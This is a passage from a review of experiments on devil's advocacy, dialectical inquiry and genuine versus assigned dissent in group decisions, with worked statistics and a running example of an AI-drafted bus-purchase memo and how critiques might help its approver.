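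Researchers who study AI advice call following a wrong recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. A critique that lowers trust in every draft by the same amount reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Schwenk's case had no single correct strategy, so his participants' independence from the expert could have been either good judgment or misplaced doubt.

People who received either conflict treatment were also more satisfied with the process than those who received only the expert report. This finding is useful for organizations that worry managers will resent being contradicted in writing.

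### Pooling the studies

By the late 1980s, these experiments had produced conflicting results, and reviewers disagreed about how to interpret them. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle a dispute over one collection of studies by combining their results statistically. He reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies and argued that meta-analysis allows stronger inferences than a traditional literature review.

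Combining a forecasting error with a judge's rating of a plan requires a common scale. The usual one is the standardized effect size. Lipsey and Wilson (1993), in *The Efficacy of Psychological, Educational, and Behavioral Treatment*, give the typical formula as

d = (Mₜ − M꜀)/s

where Mₜ is the average score of the group that received the treatment, M꜀ is the average of the comparison group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In a comparison of devil's advocacy with the expert approach, the treatment group reads the critique and the comparison group reads only the report.

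Suppose forecasts miss by an average of 6 points without a critique and 5 points with one, and the standard deviation is 2. The effect is 0.5, with smaller errors counted as better. If judges in another study rate plans at 60 out of 100 without a critique and 65 with one, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect is also 0.5. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the average person with the critique does better than about 69% of people without it.

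For comparison, Lipsey and Wilson collected 302 meta-analyses of psychological, educational and behavioral treatments. One pooled 475 studies of psychotherapy and found an average effect of 0.85. Another pooled 397 studies of programs for juvenile delinquents and found an average effect on delinquency of 0.17. Even an effect that small could be worth having if the treatment is cheap and the outcome serious, and so could a small effect from a critique that takes five minutes to read.

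A standardized effect measures the size of a difference relative to the spread of scores, not its importance. In a meta-analysis, an increase of half a standard deviation in the number of strategic alternatives has the same effect size as a reduction of half a standard deviation in forecasting error. The department head would much prefer the reduction in error, because she has to keep her fleet running through January and three more ideas about bus routes won't help her do that.

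Pooling the results of several experiments can lead to a different conclusion from counting how many succeeded. If ten experiments each compare 20 people who read a critique with 20 who don't, and the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, each experiment has only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A reviewer who counts successes will probably find three or four and may decide that the evidence is mixed. A reviewer who averages all ten effects will find a clear benefit, because the random errors largely cancel out. Averaging does not remove errors that all the studies share. If every researcher put the critique last, the average would contain the same order effect as the individual studies.

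In a second meta-analysis, published in 1990, Schwenk found that devil's advocacy was generally more effective than the expert approach. He also distinguished between well-structured tasks, which have a defined question and a way to score the answer, and ill-structured ones, in which people must first decide what the problem is and which facts matter. Forecasting a ratio from three cues is a well-structured task, while planning a company's future is an ill-structured one. Replacing a city's buses is also mostly ill structured, even though the memo's flaw is a matter of simple arithmetic.

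The results did not show dialectical inquiry to be better on ill-structured tasks, which is awkward for its supporters. As *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* explained in 1978, advocates proposed the method for ill-structured problems because quantitative models already worked for relatively well-structured ones. Supporters could still object, as Mitroff and Mason had, that reading two plans is not the same as debating them.

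Schwenk also found neither conflict procedure superior to the other. This is compatible with the finding that devil's advocacy beat the expert approach while dialectical inquiry had no such clear success. As a hypothetical example, suppose that devil's advocacy improves on an expert report by 0.30 and dialectical inquiry by 0.15, and that each comparison, including the one between the two procedures, has a standard error of 0.10. The first gain is three standard errors from zero, which is convincing. The second gain and the gap between the procedures are each only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so neither would be statistically significant. Schwenk's result therefore means that the studies could not distinguish the procedures, and a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

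De Dreu and Weingart (2003), who studied conflict in teams, report that Schwenk found better judgments among individuals exposed to a devil's advocate than among those who were not. They cite this to support the idea that low levels of conflict can benefit people. Their summary is reasonable but covers only the favorable half of Schwenk's result. Also, someone reading a critique alone is not in conflict with anybody, so the benefit could come from the information in the critique. If so, a plain list of corrections might work equally well.

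The comparison with the expert approach leaves the same doubt, since people in the devil's advocacy condition also had more to read. A better comparison would give the other group an extra page of the same length and quality that doesn't criticize anything, such as further background on the cues. If people who read the critique still did better, their advantage would have to come from the criticism.

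### Reading an AI draft

Schwenk's 1990 result is the best reason in this group of studies to attach a critique to an AI draft. An approver who reads a draft without a critique is in something like the expert condition, and adding a critique generally improved on that condition. The studies also resemble the approver's situation in a way that the case reports don't, because a single reader has two documents and can't question the writer of either.

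The main difference is that the researchers prepared the critiques. They had written or chosen the expert's report, and in the forecasting task they also knew the true rule. They could criticize an expert for overrating inventory turnover, for example, without having to discover the error. The experiments therefore test whether people can use a competent critique, not whether a challenger can produce one.

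A challenger has to find a flaw before an approver can correct it, and experiments with prepared critiques can help to estimate only how often people correct a flaw once it has been pointed out. If people made good use of nine in ten prepared critiques, an organization whose challenger found 60% of the flaws could expect to correct 54% of all flaws, and one whose challenger found 10% could expect to correct 9%, although both might cite the same experiments as evidence for their procedure.

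A prepared critique is also likely to be shorter and more focused on important flaws than a real challenger's. A researcher who adapted the bus memo for an experiment would probably give participants a paragraph on the summer range tests, and most would see its importance. The department head is more likely to receive nine objections, with the range tests seventh, between a question about insurance and a complaint about the charging schedule. She has to recognize the one that matters, and a study with a single well-chosen critique doesn't measure that skill.

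Participants in the forecasting task also have less to search through. They get three accurate cues and are uncertain only about how to weigh them. The forty figures in an AI draft may include some that are false or, like the bus range, true only under conditions that the main text doesn't mention, and better weighting can't correct a wrong figure. In the standard multiple-cue task, people also learn the correct figure after each forecast, so they can gradually learn whether to trust the expert or the critic more. The department head approves only one bus purchase and doesn't find out until January whether the advice was right.

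The old design would not be hard to adapt. A researcher could take real AI drafts, half of them sound and half with a planted flaw, and attach to each either a critique that correctly names a specific problem, an equally fluent but mistaken critique, or a neutral page of the same length. Comparing the correct critique with the neutral page on flawed drafts would show how well approvers use a good objection, while the mistaken critique would show how much damage a bad one does on sound drafts. The researcher could then replace the prepared critiques with ones from an actual challenger who doesn't know which drafts are flawed. This would also test whether the challenger can find the flaw, a step that Cosier and Schwenk's participants never had to rely on.

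## Experiments in which groups argue over a decision

In most group experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, participants write the challenge themselves instead of receiving a competent critique from a researcher. These experiments therefore come closer to testing whether a challenger can produce a useful objection. They also add some of the social pressure that is missing when people read alone, because students have to criticize a classmate's plan face to face and the group can't finish until its members settle on a decision.

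### Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan

Several later studies copied or adapted an experiment that David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published in 1986. As Simko describes it, groups of MBA students analyzed a business case, produced recommendations and listed the assumptions behind them. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some used devil's advocacy and the rest used the consensus approach. In the dialectical groups, one subgroup set out its plan, and the other then wrote a counterplan that negated the first plan's assumptions. Judges who taught or did research in management then rated the recommendations and the assumptions.

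Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

In the studies that used written critiques, people who received a critique also had more to read. The 1986 experiment avoids this weakness because all its groups analyzed a case without an outside critic, so the conflict groups seem to have made better use of what their own members knew. They may also have worked longer, since two subgroups can't debate until both have written a plan, and the extra time could explain some of the gain.

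The advantage in assumptions makes sense given the instructions. A critic can attack a recommendation without mentioning an assumption, for example by saying that it costs too much, but someone who has to write a counterplan by negating assumptions must first identify them. With the bus memo, the second subgroup would have to go through the list and reverse "one supplier is cheaper" and perhaps "the range is 300 kilometers". Even with better assumptions, dialectical inquiry did not produce clearly better recommendations.

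Simko objected that in this version of dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup's counterplan depends on what the first subgroup proposed, so the debate may never reach options unrelated to either plan. He quoted Churchman, who asked how the original plan came to dominate when it was only one of many possible alternatives. An AI draft could limit debate in the same way. If the memo proposes 60 electric buses, a team told to oppose it will probably propose other buses and may not ask whether the city should redesign its longest routes.

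### Middle managers and practice

In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. Groups that used either conflict procedure again made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Members of these groups reported re-evaluating their own assumptions and recommendations more, but they accepted the group's decision less. The two conflict procedures did not differ, so the advantage in assumptions that dialectical inquiry had shown with MBA students did not reappear.

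These managers knew something about planning, which partly answers Mitroff and Mason's objection that experiments used naive people. But the managers had no personal stake in the case, because they were arguing about somebody else's company and wouldn't lose their own budgets if the other side won.

As the groups in the experiment gained experience, they made better decisions in less time, re-examined their ideas more critically and reacted more favorably to the process. They improved under all three approaches, so the result doesn't show that conflict procedures in particular need practice. Whichever procedure they use, managers who work through another case know each other better and have a clearer idea of what the researchers expect. A researcher could separate these influences by also giving the later case to some newly formed groups.

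The findings on time and reactions are still useful to an organization planning a trial. A department that holds one devil's advocacy session and hears that it was slow and unpleasant may be judging the procedure at its worst.

### Groups compared with their own members

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared what groups produced with what their members could do individually, because a group can outperform other groups and still make poor use of its best member's abilities. According to Simko, Schweiger and Sandberg used the same design as in 1986.

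A group's plan can be better than its average member's but worse than its best member's, so both comparisons are needed. In a hypothetical group, four members write plans that judges score at 50, 55, 60 and 75, for an average of 60. If the group's plan scores 70, the discussion has improved on the average member's plan, but the organization would have done better to adopt the best member's. Only a score above 75 would mean that the group had produced a better plan than any member wrote alone.

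Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups both produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. Dialectical inquiry groups also beat their best member on both measures, and devil's advocacy groups beat theirs on recommendations. Schweiger and Sandberg found no significant difference between the consensus groups and either their average or their best member.

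It is hard for a group to outscore its best member. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of four people will on average score about one standard deviation above the mean. Part of that lead will be luck, because judges' scores are somewhat erratic and the highest of four is likely to be one that the judges overrated. The group's score isn't selected as the highest of several, so it isn't inflated in this way.

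The result for consensus groups is less conclusive. A difference can fail to reach significance because a study is small, so consensus discussion may have helped a little. The direct comparisons between procedures are better evidence that it helped less than assigned opposition did.

Whether a group needs to beat its best member depends on the task. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study by Murrell and colleagues, which found that high-conflict procedures such as devil's advocacy improved decisions on disjunctive tasks, in which the group can succeed if one member has the right answer. They did harm on additive tasks, in which everyone's contributions add up, and made no difference on conjunctive tasks, in which the weakest member limits the result. Finding the flaw in the bus memo is close to a disjunctive task, because one person who knows about cold batteries is enough if the others listen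 to her. Writing the twelve-page memo is more additive, and constant criticism might only slow the writers down.

However, Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged, in a passage that Simko quotes, that they had given participants the material from a single source, whereas real decision makers have to learn what information they need and where to find it. The bus memo's appendix at least included the test dates. If the supplier had left them out, somebody would have had to suspect a problem and telephone the supplier, which a group may never do even if it argues well about the material it has.

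### Why a rating is not a count of flaws

Judges in these experiments rated one set of recommendations above another for a mixture of reasons. They did not start with a list of errors in the case and check which ones each group had caught, so a higher-rated set could still contain a serious flaw.

Suppose judges score two revised versions of the bus memo from 1 to 7 on five criteria and average the scores. Plan A is well argued but keeps the summer range figure, while Plan B is duller but corrects it.

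| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | 6 | 5 |
| Use of evidence | 6 | 5 |
| Control of costs | 6 | 5 |
| Preparation for risks | 6 | 5 |
| Whether the buses can run the routes | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Plan A wins, although its buses will stop in January. The last criterion counts for only one fifth of the average, but failing it makes the other four nearly irrelevant. The judges in this example at least noticed the problem. If they had missed it too, they might have given Plan A another 6, for an average of 6.0.

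Using several judges doesn't solve this. Agreement among them shows that they apply similar standards, but three professors can agree even if they all skipped the appendix. If a case has no known error, they also have nothing to check their judgments against.

Ratings of assumptions come closer to detecting flaws, since the error in the bus memo is an assumption. A judge who knew about the winter range would give a low score to a group that stated "the buses can cover every route" and a high score to a group that questioned it. But a judge who didn't know might reward the first group for stating an important assumption clearly.

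*The Value of Task Conflict to Group Decisions* (2011) reports an experiment in which groups of four chose between two entrepreneurial investments. Because the choice was subjective, the researchers measured bias rather than whether the choice was right. They defined bias as how far people interpreted new information in favor of whichever investment was already leading. They created conflict in some groups by giving members a preference for one investment or the other. Those groups showed less bias than people working alone, and groups without the added conflict showed the most.

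This bias could easily hide the flaw in the bus memo. Someone who already likes the plan may be reassured that the supplier tested the range at all, even though the test was in July, while someone who prefers hybrids is more likely to ask about the range in January. The experiment therefore gives a plausible reason why opposition might help a group notice a flaw, though a less biased reader can still overlook an appendix.

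In the same study, groups that reached an early consensus showed the most bias, whether or not the researchers had created conflict in them. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign groups to agree early. Members prone to biased reading may have agreed sooner because of that bias.

In the 1986 and 1989 experiments, experts preferred the plans written by groups with assigned opposition, but we can't convert this advantage into a detection rate.

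### Business games

Chanin and Simko also objected to relying on judges because a one-off case ends as soon as the group has written its plan, whereas a computer simulation can record a strategy's results over time. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), they repeated the 1986 design with the Executive Game, a simulation in which teams run competing companies. Sixteen groups of four undergraduates played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played in a single day. The conditions were dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus and a control.

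Dialectical inquiry groups budgeted significantly more for plant and for research and development than any other groups. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign that they were better positioned for the long term, because both kinds of spending can raise capacity or profit margins later in the game. They suggested that examining assumptions makes a group take the distant future more seriously.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the two budgets show only how much the teams decided to invest. A team can build a factory that it never uses at full capacity, so we need to know that the extra spending paid off before crediting dialectical inquiry with better strategy.

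The samples were even smaller than in Cosier and Aplin's postal experiment, with only two groups of managers and four groups of students in each condition. If each group counts as one observation, a difference between two conditions has to exceed about 2.8 standard deviations for the managers, and about 1.5 for the students, to reach significance. The differences that reached significance are therefore probably overestimates.

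In his dissertation, Simko used the same kind of game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and recorded return on investment and cost per unit as well as the two budgets. He compared consensus with dialectical inquiry and with a new version of dialectical inquiry that he called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups develop separate plans and then swap them, so that each has to argue for the other's recommendations. The swap is meant to stop people from defending a plan merely because they wrote it.

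Both dialectical methods outperformed consensus. They performed about equally well, but members of the exchange groups perceived significantly less conflict. Simko had designed the exchange method, which calls for some caution, but the game calculated the financial results, so those could not be scored in its favor. He did not test devil's advocacy, so his experiments can't show whether a plain critique would have done as well as either kind of debate.

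Financial results aren't a count of flaws either, but they can't be inflated by judges who simply like plans with long lists of assumptions. Two measures with different weaknesses therefore support dialectical inquiry, at least over consensus.

### Groups at computers

Results are much less consistent when groups work through computers. Tung and Quaddus summarize three earlier experiments with group support systems, which are programs that let members enter ideas, comment on them and vote. In 1992, Tung found that both conflict procedures produced more valid assumptions than consensus. In 1993, Tung and Heminger found this advantage only for dialectical inquiry. In 1995, Lee and colleagues found no difference in the validity of assumptions, but both conflict procedures led to better recommendations. None of the three experiments found a significant difference between devil's advocacy and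 dialectical inquiry.

Valacich and Schwenk did find a difference between the two procedures, in favor of devil's advocacy. They studied groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer. Groups in the devil's advocacy condition considered more alternative solutions to a case problem and chose better recommendations than those in the dialectical or expert conditions. The experiment had no consensus (free discussion) condition, so it doesn't contradict Schweiger's finding that both procedures beat free discussion, but it conflicts with his evidence that dialectical inquiry is at least as good as devil's advocacy.

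Groups that used computers considered more alternatives and were more satisfied with the process than groups that met in person, but they needed more rounds of voting to reach agreement. A department that moves its reviews from a meeting room to a shared document might therefore get more ideas but decide more slowly, even if it assigns no challenger.

Fjermestad's online experiment is the clearest case of no advantage. According to *Distributed Group Support Systems* (Hiltz, Dufner and colleagues, 1996), he assigned 160 computer science and information systems students to groups of four to seven. Each group had ten working days for each of two strategic problems, and its members never had to be online at the same time.

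Members of both the dialectical and the consensus groups spent the first two days writing individual recommendations. In each dialectical group, one subgroup then had two days to combine its members' ideas into a plan, and the other had the next two days to negate the plan's assumptions and write a counterplan. The whole group debated both plans for the last four days. Each consensus group had the remaining eight days to examine the case together and agree.

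The two procedures did not differ in effectiveness, and judges saw no difference in how deeply the groups had evaluated the problem. The dialectical groups needed significantly more meeting time and communication and were less willing to accept the decision. Practice made little difference, contrary to what Schweiger and colleagues had found with managers.

Reports of the experiment disagree about how deep members thought their evaluation was. Hiltz and colleagues write that the dialectical groups perceived less depth, while *Group strategic decision making* (Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues, 1995) and Fjermestad's 2005 article both report that they perceived more. Hiltz's chapter is probably wrong on this point, since the two reports that Fjermestad led agree. If so, the debate made members feel that they had looked more deeply, but the judges could not see any greater depth.

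The experiment was not large enough to show that the procedures are equally good. With an average of five or six members, 160 students make about 29 groups, or roughly 15 per procedure. On a single problem, an experiment this size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. The extra time is a firmer finding because it was statistically significant even with so few groups.

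Hiltz and colleagues suggest that the software may have raised the consensus groups to the level of the conflict groups. This seems plausible because each member of a consensus group had to form a view in writing before hearing anyone else's, so the group could not rally around the first idea mentioned. If private writing accounts for much of the benefit, an organization could get that benefit without assigning anyone to oppose anything. The experiment can't confirm this, because both conditions began with private writing.

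### Active and passive participation

Passive participants read a prepared challenge, while active ones write or debate it themselves. Fjermestad gives this difference as one reason why case studies and experiments favor different procedures, but the two bodies of evidence also differ in several other ways. Fjermestad notes that the participants were mostly practicing managers in the case and field studies and mostly students in the experiments. The managers had leaders and faced consequences, and the people who reported the cases often helped run the sessions. Any of these differences might explain why the cases favor dialectical inquiry more than the experiments do, so comparing all the cases with all the experiments can't show that participation is the cause.

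Experiments with active groups help because they change only some of these conditions. Schweiger's MBA students had no leader and no stake in the case, but they wrote and debated their own plans. Dialectical inquiry broadly did better in such experiments than in Cosier's, as we would expect if passive reading puts it at a disadvantage. It matched or slightly surpassed devil's advocacy in the experiments by Schweiger and his colleagues, and Hiltz and colleagues interpret Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as showing a slight advantage for dialectical inquiry in studies of groups.

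Dialectical inquiry may work better when groups debate than when people receive written advice, judging from two experiments with business simulations. Simko describes one in which Cosier and his colleagues had 108 undergraduates manage a small shop and gave them written planning advice. Students who received a plan with a critique earned more than those who received a plan with a counterplan in all three markets the researchers set up. In the Executive Game, where groups held an actual debate, dialectical inquiry did better on the measures of long-term investment. The experiments measured different outcomes, and the games differed in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

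Valacich and Schwenk's result looks like an exception to the pattern, since they studied groups and devil's advocacy did best. But their expert condition required a report prepared in advance. If their other groups also received a prepared critique or counterplan, the result would fit the pattern, because the members would have discussed the challenge without producing it.

To test whether the work of producing a challenge affects a group's decision, a researcher could give every group the same plan and the same amount of time. Half of the groups would write their own critique or counterplan, and the other half would receive one written by an earlier group. The documents would be about equal in quality, so any difference between the halves would come from the work of producing the challenge.

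The answer would help the department head decide how to use an AI challenger. If she only reads a list of objections that an AI system wrote, she is a passive participant, and the experiments in which groups wrote their own challenges may overstate what she will gain. She and her staff could stay active by writing their own objections before reading the system's, though the meeting would take longer.

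The leadership that Fjermestad found missing from the experiments is harder to reproduce. Chanin and Simko doubt that company planners will attack an idea by completely contradicting it, as dialectical inquiry requires. Simko adds that people will debate less enthusiastically if top management seems to like the original plan. A student risks nothing by calling a plan hopeless, but a bus depot supervisor may hesitate to say the same about a memo favored by the department head who approves his budget. The experiments probably overestimate how freely people will object when their boss is present.

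### Satisfaction and carrying out the decision

Schweiger and his colleagues twice found that assigned opposition improved the decision but left people less willing to accept it. This might matter a great deal, because the people who argue over a plan often have to carry it out. Amason and Schweiger (1994), in *Resolving the Paradox of Conflict, Strategic Decision Making, and Organizational Performance*, treat this as a general problem. An organization needs several things from its strategic decisions, and conflict apparently makes it hard to get them all at once.

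The size of the problem depends on how much worse people carry out a plan they dislike. Suppose a consensus group produces a plan worth 100 and its members carry out 90% of it, for a benefit of 90. A group with an assigned challenger produces a plan worth 110, which yields a larger benefit if its members carry out more than about 82% of it. If resentment means they carry out only 75%, the benefit is 82.5, and the department would have been better off with the consensus plan.

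This calculation assumes that more effort always helps, but it doesn't when a plan has a serious flaw. If everyone at the transport department is delighted with the original bus memo, they will order the 60 buses promptly and discover the problem in January. A more reluctant depot manager might try one bus on the longest route first.

Lower acceptance ratings may also reflect a more accurate view of the plan, since people who have heard its weaknesses for an hour know more about how it could fail than people who quickly agreed on it. They may rate their acceptance lower and still work just as hard to carry it out. The questionnaires measured how people felt about the decision, and the case experiments ended before anyone had to act on it, so they don't show whether the consensus groups would have followed through any better.

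In other experiments, people liked assigned conflict. Chanin and Simko used the same questionnaire as the 1986 experiment and expected their conflict groups to be less satisfied, but satisfaction was higher with both conflict procedures than with consensus. They report that students and managers found dialectical inquiry exhilarating, especially the debate. In Tung's 1992 experiment, satisfaction with the process was also higher under both conflict procedures. Lee and colleagues, however, found that consensus groups were more attractive to their members than dialectical groups were.

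Argument may be more enjoyable in a game, because a team sees the results and gets another chance. Simko also warns that students' ratings may partly reflect their opinion of the course or the instructor. A student who says she would gladly work with her group again knows the course is about to end, and she may be thinking of her groupmates as classmates rather than as professional planners.

The kind of conflict probably matters more than the amount. Tung and Quaddus distinguish conflict over the issues, which helps a group understand its task, from interpersonal conflict, which distracts from it. If the operations manager dislikes the final bus plan because she still doubts the range figure, the department can settle her doubt by testing a bus in the cold. But a test won't help if she dislikes the plan because a colleague spent an hour making her look foolish, and she may then keep her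 next doubt to herself.

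## Experiments comparing assigned with genuine dissent

When a researcher tells some members of a group to attack a plan, the other members know the attackers may not believe what they are saying. Several psychologists have compared this assigned dissent with genuine dissent. The comparison matters to the department head with the bus memo because she could appoint a challenger or look for somebody who already doubts the plan.

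### The same words from a believer and a role-player

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocacy for years before she began testing it in 1998. In 2001, she and her colleagues published two experiments, each comparing a devil's advocate with a genuine dissenter who used exactly the same words. She describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

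In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from an earlier test of the case that people would prefer a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

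A program supplied the arguments that then appeared on each screen. Two of the other three people seemed to agree with the participant. In one condition the third, B, also seemed to agree. In the other two conditions B argued for a high award. Participants in one of these believed this was B's true opinion, while those in the other believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and separated "internal" ones, which were the participants' own, from "external" ones, which paraphrased the case material or someone else's comment. They also coded whether the thoughts favored the participant's own position or considered both sides.

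People who had faced a genuine dissenter generally had the most internal thoughts and gave balanced attention to the two sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their own position. Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy seems to do the opposite of what its users want, because people respond by convincing themselves that they were right.

This goes further than the comparison Nemeth describes. The experiment included groups with no dissent, but her account compares defensive thoughts only between the two kinds of dissent, and it gives the direction of the difference without its size. Her account would still be accurate if, for example, people listed six thoughts in their own favor when nobody objected, five when a devil's advocate objected and three when a genuine dissenter did. In that case, the devil's advocate would have made people more defensive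 than the genuine dissenter did, but slightly less defensive than they were with no opposition.

Participants in the first experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied what participants knew about her view. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenter typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one condition she was simply a dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her own view, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

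People who had faced the plain dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. Even the advocate who openly believed her own arguments did worse than the plain dissenter. The two had the same opinion and typed the same words, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the part.

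George Ball, whose sincere opposition Johnson described as devil's advocacy, was in much the same position. If Nemeth's result applies to cabinet meetings, the label alone could have led Ball's colleagues to give his arguments less thought. But Ball was debating a war with colleagues who had known him for years, which is very different from student-style problem solving over a computer.

Nemeth also argues that dissent stimulates thought even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, genuine dissent may have a benefit that a detection rate would not measure. For example, a finance officer might sincerely but wrongly believe that the bus supplier will go bankrupt, and his worry might lead the department head to reread the memo and notice the dates of the range tests herself. Neither experiment tested this, because the researchers counted thoughts and solutions and had not hidden an error for anyone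 to find.

### Which articles a group asks to read

Nemeth's participants read messages from an opponent whose words the researchers controlled. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied people who argued for themselves. They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations, asked each for a preference, and formed groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others two disagreed with the third. The researchers also had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy, which gave four combinations to compare.

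They wanted to know how one-sided a group would be in choosing what to read next. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, explain the method. A group first makes a preliminary decision, for example to invest in country A instead of country B. The researchers then offer it further material, such as experts' evaluations, and summarize each item in a sentence that makes clear which option it supports. The group chooses the items it wants its members to read. Its bias is

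bias = number of supporting items − number of conflicting items

so a group that asks for four articles in favor of country A and one against has a bias of 3.

The department head faces a similar decision if she leans toward approving the bus memo and has time to read only three of ten background documents. If she chooses two about the supplier's discount and one about the reliability of electric motors, she won't open "Range losses in cold climates", and reading the other three carefully won't make up for that.

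Devil's advocacy made groups' choices less one-sided, but genuine disagreement did so more effectively. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report this result in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, a chapter summarizing their research program. The chapter and the 2002 article come from the same team and may draw on the same groups, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

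Some of the advantage of genuine dissent could come from averaging. Suppose each member of a three-person group requests four articles that support their own preference and one that opposes it. If all three prefer country A, the group's average bias toward A is 3. If one member prefers B, her requests have a bias of 3 toward B, and the group's average bias toward A falls to 1. The group then looks more open-minded, although no member is. A devil's advocate who privately prefers A has no such wish to read articles supporting B.

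In 2000, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues compared groups' choices of what to read with what their members had requested individually. According to Kerschreiter and colleagues, like-minded groups were more biased than their members' individual requests would predict, and divided groups were less biased. So discussion changed what people wanted to read, beyond just averaging their preferences.

In the 2002 experiment, confidence was an important mediator, meaning a step through which disagreement affected the search. The idea is that a group with a real dissenter feels less sure of its preliminary decision, and a less certain group is more willing to read the other side. Researchers usually estimate such a chain as

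total effect = direct effect + ab

where a is the effect of disagreement on confidence and b is the change in bias that goes with each point of confidence. Suppose that disagreement lowers confidence by 2 points on a ten-point scale, and that each point lost goes with a fall of 0.4 articles in bias. Confidence then accounts for 0.8 articles. If divided groups have a bias 1.2 articles lower overall, two thirds of the effect passes through confidence.

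The evidence for the second link in the chain is weaker than for the first, because researchers can assign people to divided or like-minded groups but only measure how confident each group becomes. A good argument for country B may make a group both less confident and more curious about B, without the doubt causing the curiosity.

It makes sense that a devil's advocate would lower a group's confidence less than a real dissenter does. If three colleagues all prefer country A and one of them argues for B as instructed, they still know that all three prefer A. But a real dissenter also lowers confidence when the majority is right. That doubt does little harm if it only leads the group to read two more articles, and more harm if it leads the group to drop a sound plan.

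### Money for a failing plan

Organizations also need opposition after a decision, when a plan has started to go wrong and somebody proposes to spend more on it. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a losing investment or add to it. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment on this tendency. The researchers asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used their answers to form like-minded and divided groups of three. Some groups of each kind had an assigned devil's advocate, and every group made a series of decisions.

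Escalation fell in groups that had both genuine disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. The benefit came from combining the two, which fits neither the view that a devil's advocate is useless nor the view that one can replace real disagreement.

One possible reason is that a lone dissenter who loses the first vote may get tired of disagreeing and decide to stop annoying the other two members, while a devil's advocate keeps the question open for the next round. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity and that a single challenger can liberate other people, even if the challenger is wrong. An assigned challenger could do this only for people who have a doubt to express. Mason's debate at RMK Abrasives also combined a real disagreement with a formal procedure.

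Less escalation isn't always better. Suppose the city has spent $20 million on chargers for its electric buses and needs another $10 million to finish. It should stop if the finished network would be worth $8 million, but carry on if it would be worth $12 million, even though it will have spent $30 million in total. The first $20 million shouldn't affect the decision because the city can't recover it either way. A group that cuts its spending after bad news could therefore be right or wrong, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the behavior they observed was rational.

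### Why a role might weaken an objection

The most obvious explanation is that a role-player argues less persistently. Someone who believes the buses will fail in January will bring it up again after the first reassuring answer, while a colleague assigned to object may let it drop when the meeting runs late. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites earlier research showing that the role can also threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group, a risk that disappears if an AI system plays the part. Persistence can't explain Nemeth's results, since her dissenters and devil's advocates delivered the same script, but it could have contributed in the German experiments, where members spoke for themselves.

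Nemeth thinks listeners treat a role-player differently because they know she is acting, even when her words match her beliefs. They can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they have little reason to work out a good answer. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, offers the related idea that people usually expect others to agree with them and think harder when someone unexpectedly disagrees. An assigned objection isn't surprising, because listeners already know why the speaker is objecting.

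Listeners may even be right to discount the fact that an appointed challenger objects. Suppose that 20% of plans have a serious flaw, and that a depot supervisor speaks up unasked about 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw once he has spoken up is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

so his decision to speak triples it, before anyone has considered what he said. An appointed challenger objects to every plan, so the mere existence of her objection leaves the probability at 20%. Only its content can change anyone's mind.

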